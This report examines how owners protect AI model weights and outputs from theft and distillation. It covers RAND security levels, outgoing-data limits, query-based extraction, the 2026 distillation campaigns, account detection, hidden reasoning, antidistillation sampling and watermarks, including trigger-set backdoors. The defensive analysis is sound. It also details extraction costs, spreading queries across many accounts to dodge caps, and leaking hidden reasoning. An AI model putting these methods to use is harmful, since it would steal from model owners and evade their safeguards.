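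Protected hardware offers stronger protection. Many phone processors have a separate area that neither the rest of the phone nor its owner can normally read. The app can decrypt the weights and run the model inside this area. The area usually has little memory and can't use the faster chips that normally run neural networks, so the model runs more slowly. The company has to measure the slowdown with its own model on the cheapest phone it supports. Suppose a diagnosis takes 50 milliseconds normally and 400 in the protected area (both figures are invented). A farmer who photographs one leaf at a time would hardly notice, but an app that analyses live video would drop from 20 frames per second to between two and three.

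The company could protect only a few layers of the network to recover some speed. A thief would then get the remaining layers and try to retrain the missing ones. Whether they succeed depends on their data, so the company should try the same retraining itself, using as many photographs as the attacker has in its threat model, which is 8,000 for the two-person firm.

The most reliable protection is to leave the best model out of the app. The company can ship a small classifier for the common diseases and have the app send difficult photographs to a server. Someone who extracts the weights from the app then gets only the small classifier. However, farmers without a signal get a worse service, and attackers could still try to copy the server's model by querying it.

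### Broken licences

Someone who intends to break an open-weight model's licence needs hardware that can run the model, but no skill at intrusion. A laptop is enough for a small model. Kimi K3 is so large that the hardware it requires probably stops more potential copiers than its licence does.

Access control can protect weights only until the owner publishes them, and RAND's security levels don't cover published models. Requiring people to apply for a download keeps little of that control. Meta did this with LLaMA, and it took only one approved recipient to leak the weights.

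### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Attacker | Examples | Level | What it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
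| OC2, professional opportunists | Skilled individuals, capable groups on a low-priority job | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
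| OC4, routine operations by leading states | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protected processors, four layers |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations | SL5 | Storage on a completely separate network, eight layers |

An OC5 operation can involve the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1bn. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built data centres with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. The operator would have to accept limited connectivity and software that it can't freely change.

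The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore the more dependable guide, and they are also the ones most owners can afford.

A resource-limited attacker could belong to almost any of these categories. RAND's scale measures ability to break in, combining funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure. A shortage of training data or processors doesn't determine an attacker's place on it. The two-person firm is probably OC1, but if it recruits an employee of the leaf company who can copy the weights, the company faces an insider, which is OC3. A crime syndicate may have no machine-learning engineers and still be very good at intrusion. A state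 agency has already paid for its tools, so one more operation can cost it little extra.

The person who uses the model also needn't be the person who stole it. Most people who downloaded LLaMA could hardly have broken into Meta. A thief might instead sell copies. Ten buyers at $50,000 each would pay for a $400,000 intrusion that none of them could afford alone, and A would still be only $50,000 for each buyer. The owner should therefore choose a security level based on who might steal the weights for use, sale or publication, because the eventual user's budget is a poor guide to how well the thief can break in.

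### Fewer people and fewer machines

Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them or losing control of an account. With 200 people and independent risks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18% a year. With 20 people it is 2%. The 0.1% is invented, and nobody is likely to know the real figure, but giving fewer people access lowers the risk whatever the figure is.

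RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Much of this conflict goes away if researchers can run and fine-tune the model through software that never gives them the weights file, because the group that can copy the weights may then be much smaller than the group that uses them.

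The weights also need to be kept on few machines. RAND treats this centralisation as a precondition for many other controls. An alert when somebody reads an entire weight file, for instance, is more useful on three servers than on 300, because fewer legitimate jobs set it off. A forgotten backup on a test server can undo the protection of the main copy, so the owner needs an inventory of every copy, including those held by hosts and partners, before paying for stronger protection for any of them.

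### Encryption and protected processors

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer as long as the thief doesn't also get the key, so RAND wants a dedicated system to manage the keys at SL2. Encryption doesn't protect weights in use, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt them first, and an intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory.

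Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only in a protected area. Before the owner's key system releases the key, the processor provides cryptographic evidence of the machine's hardware and software, so a machine with altered software should get no key. The server's administrators can't read the weights either, which makes the method useful when a host or partner runs the model.

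RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. An owner considering it today should measure the loss of speed on its own workload, as with phones. The owner should also check that the approved software can't export the weights, because the hardware protects a badly written program as well as it protects a good one.

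### Limiting outgoing data

A large model takes time to send. If a thief can send data at a rate r, a file of size S takes

t = S / r

An owner can slow the theft of weights by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. At 100 kB per second, a 1 TB file takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to copy out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that such a limit works however the thief got in, because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network.

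But 10 GB may hold more of a model than it appears to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, because they can accept a compressed file that needs further training before it works well. A limit based on the uncompressed file size would then be far too high.

The next table shows how much lower the limit would have to be. Its last column uses Brown and colleagues' estimate that an average user of a text service receives 240,000 bits a day (30 kB, or about ten pages).

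| Size of the thief's file | Time at 100 kB/s | Limit that restores 116 days | Text users it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 116 days | 100 kB/s | 288,000 |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 7 days | 6.25 kB/s | 18,000 |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 28 hours | 1 kB/s | 2,880 |

The times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. If the thief can use only a tenth of it without disrupting the service, the theft takes ten times as long.

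Brown and colleagues measure the 16-fold reduction against 16-bit weights, but ordinary methods for running models efficiently already shrink those about fourfold. In their main test, they compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, a reduction of about 14 times, and then trained it further. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. If the owner's 1 TB file already stores its weights at 4 bits, the same compression makes it only 3.5 times smaller, and sending it at 100 kB per second takes 33 days instead of the 7 days implied by a 16-fold reduction.

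A model with 7 billion weights did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, less than 11 times smaller than the original, though it also received much less training after compression. The evidence for higher compression figures is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed 160 times, but they didn't test whether the model still worked. An owner could reasonably plan for compression of 16 times and treat 100 times as a possibility, particularly as Brown and colleagues' measurements suggest that larger models compress better.

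A limit slows the theft, which gives the owner more time to notice it. If the owner has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the chance of missing a transfer that lasts T days is 0.99ᵀ, which is 31% for 116 days and 93% for 7 days. A tight limit with poor monitoring therefore does little to protect against theft of a compressed file, and better monitoring may be cheaper than a limit that affects customers.

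Compression also helps the owner, because text compresses more easily than weights do. The service can shrink its answers before they leave the protected servers. If they shrink to a quarter of their size, a limit of 6.25 kB per second is enough for 72,000 users instead of 18,000. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, proposing that the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model outside those servers, which would write the full text for the customer.

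Video is a much bigger problem. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives half an hour of video a day, along with voice, images and text, uses as much outgoing data as 38,500 text-only users. They suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images, sound and video, so that the servers with the valuable weights send out only text.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that legitimate users need hardly notice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal service. Either view can be right, depending on the model and the service. A text service with a huge model and a few thousand customers can set a limit that delays a thief for months. The leaf classifier is only 80 MB and could be copied in 13 minutes at 100 kB per second, so its owner should spend the money on controlling who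 can open the file. Limits on a network connection also don't stop an employee from taking the weights out on a portable drive.

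## Limiting what can be copied through queries

A thief who can't reach the weights can still open a customer account and ask the model questions. Limits on outgoing data don't stop this, because the company has to send customers the answers they pay for, and those answers are small. The leaf company's diagnoses of 8,000 photographs would fit in a file smaller than one photograph.

### Training a substitute

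To copy a classifier, the attacker sends unlabelled photographs to the service, trains a network on most of the photographs and the service's answers, and uses the rest to check how often the network agrees with the service.

In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) copied image classifiers by querying them with 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public image collection. Their targets included classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries. The classifiers returned only the name of the most likely class. The attacker usually started from a foundation model, a free network already trained on 14 million images, and trained only its last layer, which takes little computing.

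With a chat model, each answer is a text. The thief fine-tunes an existing model, called the student, to make the owner's answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the prompt and the answer so far.

Chat models can supply other training material. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, producing grades that serve as a training signal. Other prompts can produce tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

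### What the answers save

Building a classifier means paying for data, labels and computing. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that copying a model through queries spares an attacker only the labelling. They tested this on a traffic-sign classifier that was trained on 39,000 photographs and had 96.1% accuracy. The copy reached 94.0% accuracy when the queries were 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 78.7% when they were 100,000 pictures of faces, and 8.0% when they were random noise. An attacker with no photographs of traffic signs therefore used more than twice as many pictures as the owner and still got a less accurate model.

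Li and colleagues also timed the attack, but their result is ambiguous. They write that extraction "saves some training time" and give a figure of "12.80 ± 6.72%" of the time needed to train from scratch, which could mean that the thief saves 12.8% of that time or needs only 12.8% of it. The second reading seems likelier, because the thief in this test had 5,000 photographs, which is 12.8% of 39,000. The figure omits the time spent generating query images. With that time included, the attack took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch with labelled data.

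That result is now mostly of historical interest, since a thief who has suitable photographs doesn't need to generate any. Another of their tests is more useful, and shows that the owner's answers were hardly better for training than ordinary labels. A model distilled on 12.8% of the training photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, and a model trained on the same photographs with their true labels reached 95.0%.

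Foundation models reduce the data and computing a thief needs. In Raj and Varma's attack on a classifier of indoor scenes, the copy reached 25.4% agreement with the classifier when it started from ResNet-34, an older and smaller network, and 46.8% when it started from the foundation model ViT-L/16. Both copies were made with the same 5,000 queries.

Raj and Varma also conclude that classifiers built on foundation models are easier to steal. On CIFAR-10, their substitute model agreed with a ViT-L/16 classifier on 94.3% of pictures but with a ResNet-18 classifier on only 73.2%. However, that ResNet-18 classifier was only 80.7% accurate, while the substitute was 83.0% accurate. When the owner trained every layer instead of just the last, the substitute agreed with a ResNet-34 classifier on 94.0% of pictures and with one built on the foundation model ViT-B/16 on 91.1%. The evidence that foundation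 models help thieves is therefore stronger than the evidence that classifiers built on them are easier to steal.

On the two harder datasets, which had 67 and 256 classes, agreement reached only about 70%, even when the thief and the owner started from the same foundation model. CIFAR-10 is easy because the foundation model can already separate its ten classes well without being trained on them. A thief might not need the owner's answers for such an easy task. The leaf company can check whether its own task is this easy by training a free foundation model on a few hundred labelled photographs. If the result is nearly as good as its own classifier, query controls won't protect the business.

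If the result is much worse, the two-person firm has a good reason to copy. Labelling its 8,000 photographs at €1 each would cost €8,000, more than its whole budget. If the leaf company charges one cent per diagnosis, the same labels cost €80.

### The price of a million answers

When an attacker copies a chat model through queries, the answers can cost more than the training. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Assuming answers average 2,000 tokens, a million answers would contain 2 billion tokens and cost $100,000, excluding any charge for the prompts.

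Fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. One pass over these answers with a free model of 70 billion weights therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 940 GPU-hours, or $1,400 to $2,800, at the processor speed, utilisation and hourly rates used earlier to price Kimi K2.5's training. Three passes would cost $4,200 to $8,500. The answers cost 12 to 24 times as much as the training.

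A thief with little computing can add skills to a free model because somebody else has already paid to train it, but a million answers won't make it as capable as Fable. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum also describes the copies as inferior to the originals.

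Small collections of answers can still be useful, so limits on volume do little against someone who needs only a few thousand. The Reuters investigation describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. At Fable's price, 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $500.

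### The campaigns of 2026

The largest known cases involve companies with plenty of skill and money. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. It linked accounts to laboratories through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It used the metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

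The reported volume then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the seven laboratories it accuses and gives these totals:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
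| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Two days before Anthropic's report, on 8 September, three American security agencies published an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies make three recommendations to American AI companies:

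1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
2. Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive.
3. Share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign spread across several services.

The advisory's lists of distilled models are weak evidence about which answers went into which model. The advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025, but its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The list also includes Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after R1 too. Later versions of V3 might explain some of these entries, but GPT-5 came out after the period the advisory gives for this activity, which ends in mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could simply have downloaded.

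According to the Reuters investigation, when American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was also threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

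How much the accused companies gained is also in dispute. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' model development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The accusers can see the traffic best, but they have commercial or political interests, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

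All the accused laboratories train their own models, so they differ from the attacker that most papers on model stealing assume. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes China's AI companies as inventive and talented but very short of chips. Answers from a better model could save them research time and some experiments. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, and uses this to argue for the export controls it has long supported. This is plausible for a laboratory that also runs pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, but it doesn't apply to somebody who fine-tunes a free model for a few thousand dollars.

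The agencies object that DeepSeek's often quoted training cost of $5.6m leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they are right, an owner who used that figure to estimate the cost of training without copying would underestimate it.

### Identity checks and query limits

The leaf company could limit each account to 50 photographs a day. Few farmers would reach the limit, but the two-person firm would need 160 days to label its 8,000 photographs, and its engineer has only two months. With three accounts, the firm would need 54 days and could finish in time. The limit works only if the company can tell that the three accounts belong to one customer.

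The chat-model campaigns spread their traffic very differently. The averages below come from Infobae's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Moonshot, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

If the accounts shared the work evenly, a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have cut Alibaba's exchanges on its busiest day by about 88% and Zhipu's over its ten days by 65%, but it would not have reduced Moonshot's. Alibaba could have kept its volume under the cap by using about 30,000 accounts. That number is plausible, since Anthropic found a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

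Identity checks make each extra account more expensive. If an account costs c and sends n queries before the provider closes it, the account adds c/n to the price of each answer. If accounts cost $20 and each sends 700 queries, a million answers need about 1,430 accounts and cost an extra $29,000. Closing accounts after 70 queries raises the extra cost to $286,000, nearly three times the list price of the answers.

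Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploit most. But identity checks work poorly when users go through a reseller. The advisory describes a grey market of such resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. It also says that companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

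These savings matter a great deal at large volumes. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also averaged 2,000 output tokens, they would cost about $15m at Fable's price, as much as the final training run of a large open-weight model. Few companies would pay that for answers alone. If an owner stops people from sharing flat-rate subscriptions, a distiller has to pay closer to the list price, and copying may no longer be worth the money.

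### Detection across accounts

A provider can also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. According to Exame, Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including uninterrupted use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once.

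These signs are weaker when real customers write the prompts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own users' live conversations to Claude and training on the responses. Such traffic is as varied as ordinary use because it comes from people using a chatbot normally. The copier also gets realistic prompts for free, which a small firm without customers would have to write or buy.

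In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These are the same reduction, so the estimate probably concerns Claude's reasoning and not every answer a distiller collects. It can also cover only the distillers that Anthropic knows about. Still, if a thief spends as much as before and gets a tenth of the data, each useful answer costs ten times as much.

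The company reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which can still affect many people. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 0.1% of the honest accounts and 90% of the fraudulent ones. That is 10,000 honest accounts and 21,600 fraudulent ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts are honest. A provider that bans accounts automatically needs a quick way for honest customers to appeal.

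Better detection may also lead distillers to switch to other models. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, found its defences too hard to get past, and switched to the older Opus 4.6. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. No published evidence confirms the move to OpenAI, but both accounts suggest that an owner should protect every model still worth copying. They also support the agencies' recommendation to share information, since an account network that one company closes may already be using another company's service.

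### Hiding details of the answer

A provider can leave information out of its answers, for example by returning the name of a disease without its probability. The leaf company would gain little from this, because Raj and Varma's thief never saw probabilities and still reached 94.3% agreement on CIFAR-10. Farmers would also lose a useful warning when a diagnosis is uncertain.

Chat models produce more text worth hiding, because many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn from this reasoning how to reach the answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* compares students trained on exact reasoning with students trained on what users normally see (the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's use of tools). The students trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI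 Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Their advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning, at least when the students had a large computing budget for each answer.

Hidden reasoning can still leak through a model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active since July 2026, that obtained protected reasoning without breaking encryption or entering a database. IBTimes UK reports that the operation involved more than 15,000 users and that OpenAI linked its core to people associated with Moonshot.

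OpenAI says it has since made such leaks much rarer. In its internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Even a 0.2% rate would yield about 2,000 successes in a million attempts if the provider blocked none of the accounts, so hiding the reasoning works better alongside detection.

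Hiding the model's reasoning also leaves the final answers visible, and these may be all a thief needs to train a student model to write in a particular style or follow a company's support scripts. Honest customers, however, can no longer check how the model reached its answer.

### Altering the answers

The agencies recommend giving altered answers to users suspected of distilling a model. Help Net Security lists methods such as making the reasoning shallower, making the style inconsistent, and sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The thief then pays for training data that is less useful than it looks.

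The drawback is that an innocent suspect gets worse service without knowing why. A farmer can complain about a closed account, but not about a wrong diagnosis that looks like any other. The leaf company should never falsify a diagnosis on suspicion alone. Chat providers have more freedom to alter their answers, because one correct explanation can be less useful for training than another. The advisory warns that distillers have sophisticated ways to check the quality of their data and detect such countermeasures.

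Classifier owners have tried something similar since at least 2019, when the adaptive-misinformation defence gave misleading answers to queries that looked unlike the owner's training data. This can work against a thief who queries a leaf classifier with pictures of furniture, but the two-person firm has real leaf photographs, so it would mostly get correct answers.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in 2025, alters a chat model's choice of words for every user. The owner picks a small proxy model to stand in for the thief's student and measures its loss ℓ on some test tasks. For each possible next token v, the method estimates whether training on v would make the proxy worse at those tasks:

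Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p_θ(v | context)

Here θ is the proxy's weights, and each ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. A training step on v moves the weights in the direction that makes v more probable. If this direction also raises the loss, Δ(v) is positive, and v is a harmful token to learn from.

Calculating Δ(v) exactly for every token would take too long. The owner can instead calculate ∇ℓ once, shift the proxy's weights slightly in that direction to get a worse version of the proxy, and compare the two versions:

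Δ(v) ≈ [log p_θ′(v | context) − log p_θ(v | context)] / ε, with θ′ = θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)

where ε is a small number. The service then draws the next token with probability proportional to

exp[(1/τ) · log p_owner(v | context) + λ · Δ(v)]

The temperature τ controls how varied the output is, and λ controls the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the model answers as usual.

Suppose the model is choosing a digit in a calculation, with τ = 1, and gives the correct digit a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%. If λΔ is higher by 0.5 for the wrong digit, its probability rises to 8%. If the difference is 2, it rises to 28%. Errors like these would harm honest users, although a change between two equally good words would not. In the published experiments, which used small models on mathematics problems, stronger settings hurt the student more and lowered the original model's accuracy. An owner should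 therefore test accuracy on its customers' tasks at several values of λ before using the method.

Running the proxy twice for each token also adds about 6/70, or 9%, to the computation when the proxy has 3 billion weights and the main model has 70 billion. The protection depends on how closely the thief's student resembles the proxy, so it may not work as well against one student as against another. In mathematics or programming, where a thief can check answers automatically, they may discard the bad ones and pay for more.

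### Conversations bought second-hand

A distiller can buy third parties' conversations with a model instead of querying it. Martindale calls this route elusive compared with direct attacks. A reseller that passes requests to a chat model can log every prompt and answer. With 1,000 customers who each ask 50 questions a day, it collects a million answers in 20 days.

A reseller's customers have already paid for the answers in its log, and the reseller can sell the same log many times, so a buyer might pay far less than the $100,000 list price. A small firm that could never run thousands of accounts could then afford a large collection. The prompts also come from real users, who may not know that anyone is selling their conversations.

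Identity checks and query limits don't stop someone who buys conversation logs, because the buyer has no account. The provider can forbid resale in its contracts and audit large resellers, but it can enforce these terms only if it discovers the sale. Text watermarks that survive distillation may help it recognise a student model trained on the logs. To make the logs less useful, the provider has to hide the model's reasoning or alter its answers before knowing which conversations someone will sell. Either measure makes the service worse for every customer, but hiding the reasoning is easier to justify than using a sampling method that makes the answers less accurate.

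## Putting a watermark into a model and testing whether it survives

The owner has to put a watermark into a model before anyone steals it, without knowing how the theft will happen. The main choices are a signal in the weights, a set of secret inputs with prearranged answers, and a statistical pattern in the outputs. Testing for them requires different kinds of access to the suspect model, and a substitute trained on the original model's answers inherits some of them more readily than others.

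### A signal in the weights

To hide a message in the weights, the owner picks one layer of the network, a secret string of bits and a secret table of random numbers. Write w for the layer's weights (in practice, averages over groups of them) and Xⱼ for row j of the table. The message is then

bit j = 1 if Xⱼ · w ≥ 0, otherwise 0

where Xⱼ · w means multiplying each weight by the number in the same position and adding up the results. If w = (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and the row is (1, 2, −1), the sum is 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.9, so the bit is 0. If the message needs a 1 there, training has to push the sum above zero. The owner does this by adding a term to the loss:

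total loss = task loss + λ · watermark loss

The watermark loss is large when the bits come out wrong, and λ controls how strongly training corrects them. A real layer has thousands of weights, so small changes to many of them can store 100 bits without much harm. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven watermarks of several kinds for image classifiers. Most of them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

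To check a suspect model, the owner applies the table to the same layer and counts the bits that match the message. In an unrelated model, about half match by chance. With 100 bits the standard deviation is 5, so about one unrelated model in twenty should score above 58. Lukas and colleagues arrived at the same threshold, 58%, when they tested a watermark of this kind on unmarked models. An owner who wants to accuse somebody needs a stricter threshold, such as 80 matching bits, which an unrelated model has less than a one in a hundred million chance of reaching.

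The owner can put a different message in each partner's copy, but reading it requires white-box access. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) assume in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* that a thief who runs a copy as an online service won't hand over the weights without a lawsuit. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe a two-step plan in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, in which the owner first gathers evidence through queries, then gets access to the weights through law enforcement. Some schemes embed two watermarks for this purpose. If the thief publishes the weights or puts them in an app, the owner can extract them without any of this.

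### Secret inputs with chosen answers

Secret inputs let the owner test a suspect model through an ordinary customer account. The leaf company could collect 100 abstract pictures, assign each one a random disease, and add them to its training data. A large network has enough spare capacity to memorise these pairs while it learns to recognise leaves. To test a rival's service, the company sends the same pictures and counts how often the service returns the assigned disease. The test needs only the name of the most likely disease, so a thief can't block it by hiding probabilities.

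Another scheme stamps the word "TEST" on ordinary photographs and trains the network to classify them all as cars. Yet another changes the labels of a few ordinary training photographs, so a thief who looks for strange inputs won't find any. For a language model, the owner trains it to give unusual answers to secret questions.

An unrelated model will match some of the answers by accident. Suppose there are ten classes and 100 secret inputs, and the owner draws each answer at random with equal probabilities. An unrelated model then matches each answer with probability 10%. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that it reaches a much higher share. For n independent trials that each succeed with probability p, and a threshold share a greater than p,

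P(at least a·n matches) ≤ exp(−n · [a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))])

With a threshold of 30 matches, the expression in square brackets is 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154, so the bound is e^−15.4, or about 2 in 10 million. The exact probability is lower, about 2.4 in 100 million.

This calculation assumes that the matches are independent. The owner can ensure this by drawing each answer separately and fixing the whole list before looking at any suspect model. Even a model that puts all 100 pictures in one class would then match each answer with probability 10%. If all the pictures share one secret answer, however, that model would match either all of them or none.

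Lukas and colleagues' measurements show how much this matters. They set each threshold so that about 5% of unmarked models would pass. For abstract pictures with random answers, the threshold was 15%, almost exactly what the independent calculation gives. For noisy pictures that all shared one answer, it was 49%, probably because an unmarked model tends to put most noisy pictures in the same class.

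The threshold also determines how much of the watermark a thief has to remove. If the owner requires only 20 matches out of 100, the watermark is harder to destroy, but the bound on the probability of a false match rises to 1.2%. With 400 secret inputs, the same 20% threshold gives a bound of 2 in 100 million. The extra inputs may reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, and a longer test is easier for the thief to notice. An owner who tests 1,000 suspects should multiply the bound by 1,000.

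### A statistical signal in the outputs

A chat model often chooses between almost equally good words, and a watermark can bias these choices. For each token, a secret random rule divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens. To generate the next token, the software looks up the rule for the latest token and adds a small number δ to the scores of the green tokens before turning the scores into probabilities. If two words are equally likely, only one of them is green, and δ is 1, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If only one word makes sense, the bias changes very little.

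The owner checks a text by counting its green tokens. If g of its ℓ tokens are green, and the rule makes a share γ of the vocabulary green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γℓ) / √(γ(1 − γ)ℓ)

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has z = 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts. This again assumes independence, so the owner should count a repeated phrase only once.

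A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the software that adds the bias. The owner can therefore train the model to imitate its own biased version, so that the weights themselves produce the pattern. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that does this mainly for one subject, such as health, and is meant to leave other answers unchanged. The owner then asks a suspect service questions about health and runs the test on its answers. This needs only black-box access, but it requires longer answers than a test that uses a secret question with a one-word reply.

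### What a distilled copy inherits

If a chat model's answers contain an unusually high share of green tokens, a student distilled on them may learn to favour green tokens too, without the thief knowing about the pattern. The owner can create this effect by biasing the service's answers, without changing the model's weights. The bias also appears in conversations that a reseller logs and sells.

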